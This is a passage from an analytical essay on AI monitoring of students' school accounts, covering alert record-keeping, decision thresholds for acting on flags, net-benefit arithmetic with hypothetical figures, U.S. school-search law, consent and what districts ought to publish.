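The same design would work for alerts about text. If a counselor finds out that a farewell letter is part of a short story, everyone who saw the alert should learn this at once, including the parents and any officer already on the way.

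### What should schools keep, and how can students object?

RAND recommends tracking what happens after alerts, including false positives, discipline and police involvement. Without such records, a district like Polk can't learn whether its response helps. But a permanent record that a student was once flagged for violence could count against them for years, even if a history essay triggered the flag.

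A district can keep the statistics and delete most of the personal information. For a false alarm, it might keep the category, the time, the decision and the response, but delete the name and text once the student has had time to object. Records of confirmed cases need to be kept longer, with access limited to the people helping the student. Collins and colleagues advise schools and vendors to set a specific retention period and to consult state records officers. Some systems already discard text they don't flag, while others keep a log of everything a student views. The vendor's copies need the same deletion deadline as the school's.

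Students can't contest an alert they don't know about. If staff act on an alert, they should show the student the flagged text, ask for an explanation and attach the student's answer to the record. Someone who wasn't involved in the first decision should hear any objection, and if it succeeds, the school should send a correction to everyone who received the original alert. Software shouldn't destroy the evidence. The photography students in Lawrence could prove that Gaggle had wrongly flagged their pictures for nudity only because some of them had kept copies. A school that needs to stop a file from spreading can lock it until the dispute is over.

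## Which balance of false alarms and misses can be defended?

No matter how carefully a school checks its alerts, it will sometimes act on a student who is fine or miss one who isn't. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each student correctly identified. Doctors make the same kind of decision when they consider treating a patient who may not be ill, and schools can use the rule that medical researchers worked out for it.

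### How likely must danger be before a school acts?

Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, developed the rule, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out its two ingredients. For a school, B is the net benefit of acting on a real case, meaning how much better things turn out for a student in danger if the school acts than if it doesn't. H is the net harm of acting on a false alarm. If p is the probability that the alert is real, then

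expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive, and acting is better than doing nothing, when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so a school doesn't have to put a value on either one alone. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

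How likely danger must be to justify acting on an alert depends on the response. Suppose offering help to a student who doesn't need it does 1/500 as much harm as helping a student in danger does good (H = B/500). A counselor should then offer help whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.2%. If a mistaken police visit does 1/20 as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold for sending the police is about 5%. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured them. A parent whose child spent a night in a cell would choose different values from a parent whose child died by suicide.

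The average alert in the hypothetical district has an 8% chance of being real, which is above both thresholds. But the district shouldn't send the police to all 109 flagged students, because the rule compares a police visit with doing nothing, and the district could send a counselor instead. Let B be the benefit of a justified police visit, and suppose a counselor achieves 90% of it and does B/500 of harm when the alert is false. Compared with sending a counselor, sending the police adds 0.1B of benefit if the student is in danger and 0.048B of harm if not, so the police are the better choice only if the chance of danger is above 32%. If a student may be on the way to school with a gun, a counselor might achieve only 10% of the benefit, and the threshold falls to about 5%.

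*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) reports estimated thresholds for suicide prevention among American primary care patients. Safety planning and phone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioral therapy, which takes more resources, was 1.7%. A school can't simply adopt these estimates, because they account for financial costs and describe patients. But they suggest that software whose flags are wrong 99% of the time can still be good enough for deciding whom to phone.

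The threshold also depends on how well the help works. If a counselor's help does half as much good, B halves and the threshold roughly doubles. If the school has no counselor to send, B may be close to zero, in which case hardly any alert is worth acting on. In a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software*, Collins and her coauthors write that without other support, identifying students at risk "will, at best, lead to no results".

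The benefit B and the probability p also have to describe the same students. A school that combines the high probability of suicidal thoughts with the large benefit of preventing an attempt can justify almost any response.

### Does the whole program do more good than harm?

Monitoring also affects students who never trigger an alert, so a rule for single alerts can't settle whether to monitor at all. For that, Vickers and colleagues use a measure called net benefit:

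net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × (H ÷ B)

In the district of 10,000 students, with its 9 real alerts and 100 false ones, the net benefit is 9B − 100H. If the average false alarm does B/50 of harm, the false alarms do 2B of harm in total and the net benefit is 7B, equivalent to finding seven students in danger with no false alarms. If the average false alarm does B/10 of harm, the total harm is 10B and the program does more harm than good, even before counting the chilling effect. The program breaks even when the average false alarm does about B/11 of harm.

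The chilling effect is spread over all 10,000 students, so it can cancel the gain even if it is very small for each of them. A net gain of 7B is 0.0007B per student, which is 3.5% of the harm of one false alarm when H is B/50. If being watched for a year harms the average student at least that much, the program has no net benefit.

Vickers and colleagues describe a way to put a number on this kind of harm. A school would ask how many students it would be willing to monitor to find one real case if the classifier never made a mistake. Anyone whose answer is below about 1,430 should reject the district's program, because 1/1,430 is 0.0007. A parent who sees scanning as no worse than a teacher walking around the classroom might say 100,000, while one who compares it to reading diaries might say 500.

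The table shows how the total changes with different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Real alerts | False alerts | Net gain if H = B/500 | If H = B/50 | If H = B/10 | Chilling cost per student that cancels the gain at H = B/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original district | 9 | 100 | 8.8B | 7B | −1B | 0.0007B |
| Adults already knew about 6 of the 9 | 3 | 100 | 2.8B | 1B | −7B | 0.0001B |
| 6 of the 10 students in danger use their phones instead | 3.6 | 100 | 3.4B | 1.6B | −6.4B | 0.00016B |
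| Sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 90% | 5 | 999 | 3B | −15B | −95B | No gain to cancel |
| A good reviewer checks every alert first | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1B | 7.9B | 7.1B | 0.0008B |

The second row counts only students whom nobody would otherwise have found. I chose 3 of 9 because about a third of the worried parents surveyed about MMGuardian's alerts said they first learned of the risk from the alert. This assumption understates the benefit of alerts, which can also show parents that a problem they knew about has become urgent.

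The fourth row is based on *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis in which sensitivity was generally below 50% and specificity above 90%. Those algorithms predicted suicide and self-harm, which is harder than recognizing a message about wanting to die. But a district faces the same harder task if it wants to know which students will act, rather than which have written something worrying.

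Human review makes the biggest difference when the response is harsh. At H = B/10, a good reviewer turns a loss of 1B into a gain of 7.1B. At H = B/500, the reviewer slightly reduces the total by missing 0.9 real cases to avoid a tiny amount of harm.

A low positive predictive value is not enough to condemn a program. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* makes this argument about veterans and recommends judging an intervention by its net benefit. It adds that this calculation can show that the intervention isn't worthwhile for anyone.

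### Should schools help everyone instead?

Doctors can also treat everyone without testing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a probability of disease below which doctors should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which they should treat without testing. Similarly, a school can help nobody, only flagged students, or everyone.

If we ignore chilling, helping only flagged students is best in the original district when H is between about B/9,900 and B/11. If the harm is smaller, as it might be when the help is a crisis number printed on each laptop, the school should help every student, including the one the classifier misses. If the harm is larger, the school shouldn't act on unreviewed alerts.

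Helping everyone makes more sense when many students need help. If 14% of students have seriously considered suicide and the classifier is equally accurate at finding them, offering help to everyone is better than offering it only to flagged students whenever H is below about B/61, provided the school can give everyone the same help. A school might manage that with a classroom prevention program, but no school has enough counselors to talk at length with 10,000 students.

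The psychiatrists Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) similarly argue in *Pokorny's complaint* that services should try to give every patient adequate care instead of sorting patients by risk. They cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide.

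Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply that critics of prediction focus too much on false positives and too little on what happens to the people flagged. They are right that a false positive may do little harm if it leads only to a helpful phone call. But they also acknowledge that they know of no study of whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. Schools that monitor students lack the same kind of evidence, and unlike hospitals, they monitor mostly healthy people who never asked for help.

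### "If it saved one kid"

Many supporters of monitoring would consider this arithmetic irrelevant. Jason Matlock, the security chief of Minneapolis Public Schools, described how Gaggle flagged a student's suicide note in the middle of the night and he quickly warned the parents. "If it saved one kid", he said, "I'll take it", according to Axios' *Behind Minneapolis Public Schools' surveillance program* (2021). Sarah Trimble-Oliver, the chief information officer of Cincinnati's public schools, makes a similar argument about money in a quotation on Gaggle's website, saying that stopping one tragic event "is worth the investment of the funds".

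Matlock assumes that the software saved someone who would otherwise have died, and that none of its drawbacks could outweigh a life. His example makes the first assumption plausible. The parents knew their child was struggling but hadn't fully recognized how bad things had become, so the alert may well have mattered.

The assumption about costs is much weaker, even for someone who cares only about saving lives. The same money might save more students if the district spent it on a counselor or a prevention program. Monitoring could also lead to deaths by discouraging students from telling anyone they are in danger. Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law told The 74, an education news site, that most students in distress who are watched "are not going to share anything anymore". She may be exaggerating, but a school would probably never hear about students who stayed silent,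 though it would notice those it saved. And if saving lives justified any measure, schools could listen through laptop microphones at night, which very few supporters of monitoring would defend.

Some opponents of monitoring are just as absolute. In Gaggle's account (2022) of a VICE News documentary, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says that surveillance of children "isn't worth it" even if it saves one child's life. Gaggle may not present its critic's view generously. Taken literally, that position would rule out monitoring that saved hundreds of students and barely bothered anyone else.

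Anne Costello, a school board member in Lawrence, Kansas, acknowledged a trade-off at a board meeting in July 2024, saying that "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good", Lurye reports. To show that the trade is a good one, the board would need to know how many students the software helped and what harm it did to the others.

### Monitoring only to offer support

A more moderate position would keep monitoring but use alerts only to offer help. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the Tennessee girl's joke had been "treated as a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". Collins and her coauthors would allow monitoring under stricter conditions, including robust mental health resources and compliance with anti-discrimination law.

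The arithmetic supports compulsory monitoring best when every alert leads only to an offer of help. If H is B/500 under that policy, the original district gains 8.8B before subtracting any loss from chilling effects. Students may also be less afraid to write honestly if they know that the worst outcome is a talk with a counselor.

Keeping alerts away from the police and the disciplinary office is difficult. Patterson can advise schools on how to use Gaggle, but he doesn't make that decision, and some states require schools to report threats. Even an offer of help can create legal problems. According to The Regulatory Review, Collins and her coauthors argue that flagging a student for self-harm could amount to perceiving the student as disabled, in which case federal disability law may require the school to protect the student's privacy and prevent discrimination.

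A district could address much of this if its contract with the vendor limited police calls and barred discipline based on self-harm alerts. It would have to make exceptions for threats against others where state law requires them. Students would also need to believe these rules, and one well-known arrest could make them stop, even after years of reassurance.

### No scanning without suspicion

The students suing the Lawrence district object that it scans everyone's accounts without suspecting anyone in particular. They are asking for an injunction as well as damages, according to The Budget. EFF also opposes monitoring and urges schools to help students feel safe enough to tell a caring adult what they need.

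On this view, reading private messages is an intrusion whether or not it leads to a false alarm, and a school should need a reason to read a particular student's messages. Requiring a reason would also make alerts far more reliable. If a teacher's concern means that a student has a 1 in 20 chance of being in danger, a flag from the district's classifier raises the chance to 83%.

The best reply is that the students who most need the software are those nobody suspects. Schools also test every child's eyesight without suspecting that any particular child needs glasses. But an eye test is brief and the child knows it is happening, while monitoring software can scan what a student writes at home for years. Axios reports that in Minneapolis, only about a quarter of Gaggle's incident reports arrived between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on school days.

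### What American law requires of a school search

*New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the leading American case on school searches, doesn't settle this dispute. In 1980, a teacher at a New Jersey high school caught a 14-year-old girl smoking in a lavatory. She denied it, so an assistant vice principal opened her purse to look for cigarettes. He found them along with rolling papers, searched further, and discovered marijuana and letters that implicated her in dealing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search.

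The court ruled that the Fourth Amendment applies to public schools and that students keep legitimate expectations of privacy there. It also rejected the argument that school officials simply exercise the authority of parents. But it decided that officials don't need a warrant or probable cause to search a student. Instead, a search has to be reasonable in two respects:

- It must be justified at the start, which ordinarily means that there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it will turn up evidence that the student broke the law or a school rule.
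- Its scope must be reasonably related to its purpose, and it must not be excessively intrusive given the student's age and sex and the nature of the infraction.

This test is easiest to apply after an alert. If a student writes that they are bringing a gun to school, an administrator has good reason to read the rest of the conversation. Reading a year of the student's private messages because of one ambiguous line would be much harder to justify. The court noted that "sufficient probability, not certainty, is the touchstone of reasonableness", so a search can be lawful even if it finds nothing. It didn't define reasonable suspicion as a percentage.

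The software's original scan is harder to judge because it happens before anyone suspects the student. The court left open whether school searches always require individual suspicion, but said exceptions are generally appropriate only when the privacy interests are minimal and other safeguards limit officials' discretion. It also did not decide whether students can expect privacy in lockers, desks and other school property, a question that now matters for school laptops.

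Ten years later, the court allowed schools to drug-test student athletes at random, without suspicion. A district could argue that scanning chats serves a similar need to keep students safe. But athletes can avoid the tests by leaving the team, and most students can't refuse to use the school's computers. Courts also accept such programs only when their main purpose isn't ordinary law enforcement, so a district weakens its argument if it sends every alert straight to the police.

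*T.L.O.* also expressly left open which standard applies when school officials search together with the police. It concerns public officials, so it doesn't directly restrict an AI company that scans its own users' chats. Even if a court rules that a district may monitor students, the school board will still have to decide whether the district should.

### Letting students choose

Schools could scan only the messages of students who agree to it. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child comes close to this position. In its 2021 guidance, it states that digital surveillance of children shouldn't be routine or indiscriminate and that children should have a right to object to it, including in schools. It also asks governments to consider the least intrusive means available. But a right to object is weaker than a requirement to get students' consent, and the United States hasn't ratified the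 convention that the committee interprets.

Suppose 30% of the district's students opt in, including 3 of the 10 in danger. The district then averages 2.7 real alerts and 30 false ones. At H = B/50, the net gain is 2.1B, compared with 7B for monitoring everyone. If students who choose monitoring don't feel chilled by it, the voluntary program is better whenever compulsory monitoring would harm the average student by more than 0.00049B.

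Students who don't want to be stopped won't opt in to monitoring, but they can often avoid compulsory monitoring too, by using a phone. Students who can't bring themselves to start a conversation might well opt in, especially if they can choose which adult receives the alert.

The software could also offer help on the student's screen without telling anybody. ChatGPT already tries to steer suicidal adults toward help instead of reporting them. Processing the text on the laptop would be more private, because neither the vendor nor the school would need a copy. However, a student in immediate danger might close the window, and nobody would know to check on them. Offering only on-screen help would also not protect a classmate the student planned to hurt.

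Students could agree to answer direct questions instead of having their chats read. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening adolescents aged 12 to 18 for major depression and concludes with moderate certainty that this has a moderate net benefit. It found too little evidence to judge screening for suicide risk in children and adolescents. The recommendation applies to primary care, but depression screening is still better supported than reading students' chats.

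### What adding up the costs leaves out

The calculation so far would allow a school to punish an innocent student if enough other students benefited. Most people think that is wrong. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If wrongly punishing a student is at least ten times as bad as failing to punish a guilty one, the school needs to be at least 91% sure of a student's guilt before punishing them. An unreviewed alert with an 8% chance of being real is far below that threshold. Even a more reliable alert should only start an inquiry, because the student is entitled to have someone examine the evidence about them in particular.

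Consent changes how monitoring affects students, but it is hard to get from minors. The UN committee says that consent to process a child's data should be informed and freely given, by the child or, depending on the child's age and maturity, by a parent. Consent isn't freely given if refusing to sign a form means having no laptop. A parent's consent also doesn't fully answer a 17-year-old's objection, particularly if the student wants to ask an AI about something at home. A school could reasonably give older students more say than younger ones.

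A program with a positive total can also leave one group worse off. Suppose half of the district's students depend on school laptops and account for 5 of the 9 real alerts but 80 of the 100 false ones. At H = B/15, the program gains about 2.3B overall, but these students lose about 0.3B. The district would be harming its poorer students to benefit the others. Many people would reject that even if they accepted the total. A district can avoid it by requiring a net benefit for each group.

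Very rare attacks cause the opposite problem, because the harm is so large that it can seem to justify any response. In a given year, about 1 student in 46 million carries out an active shooter attack at a school. If the district used its classifier to identify such students, a flagged student would have about a 1 in 510,000 chance of being one. Suppose that an attack would kill five people and that acting on the alert would certainly prevent it. Acting would then do more good than harm only if a false alarm is less harmful than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the flagged student. A talk with a counselor might meet that condition, but a visit from officers with drawn guns may well not.

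These numbers depend heavily on their assumptions. An attack also traumatizes hundreds of survivors, which could make B several times larger, while most classifiers are probably far worse than this one at recognizing attackers. A school board could decide to guard against a massacre more than the expected number of deaths would justify. It should then be equally cautious about the small risk that an armed response to a false alarm kills a student.

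### What should a school publish?

A district that claims its balance of errors is justified should publish enough for parents and students to check the claim. It should report:

- what ratio of H to B it assumes for each response, and whether students and parents helped choose it
- how many alerts it received, how many were real, and how staff decided
- how many of the real cases no adult already knew about
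- how many students in danger came to light in other ways after the software missed them
- what staff did after each kind of alert, and how the students were doing months later
- how many students say in an anonymous survey that monitoring stopped them from asking a legitimate question
- how the errors and responses differed between groups of students
- what the program cost, including staff time, and what else the money could have paid for

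A district that averages 9 real cases a year could easily have 5 one year and 14 the next, so one year's results won't prove much. Small counts could also reveal who the students were. Pooling data across years or districts helps with both problems.

With these figures, people who disagree about how much harm a false alarm does can each do their own calculation. If a district reports 3 real cases that nobody knew about and 100 false alarms, anyone who puts the harm of a false alarm above about B/33 should conclude that the program isn't worthwhile. Anyone who puts it lower would still have to subtract the chilling effect from the program's net benefit.

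Outsiders can't count on getting this information afterwards. In Lawrence, Judge Vratil wrote that it was unclear "when – if ever" the district would have complied with the state's open records law without her order. She also found evidence that officials were focused on managing public perception, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. In Texas, the Knight First Amendment Institute lost its records case.

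It is better to insist on publication before a district signs the contract. *Digital Dystopia*, Marlow's report for the ACLU, includes a model law that would set standards for schools acquiring surveillance technology. The ACLU expects that its model law and decision-making tools will often lead schools to reject such products, so a district might prefer to write its own standards. Either way, the district should state in advance what result would make it end the program. For example, it might commit to stopping if three years of alerts uncover fewer than 3 previously unknown cases for every 100 false alarms.
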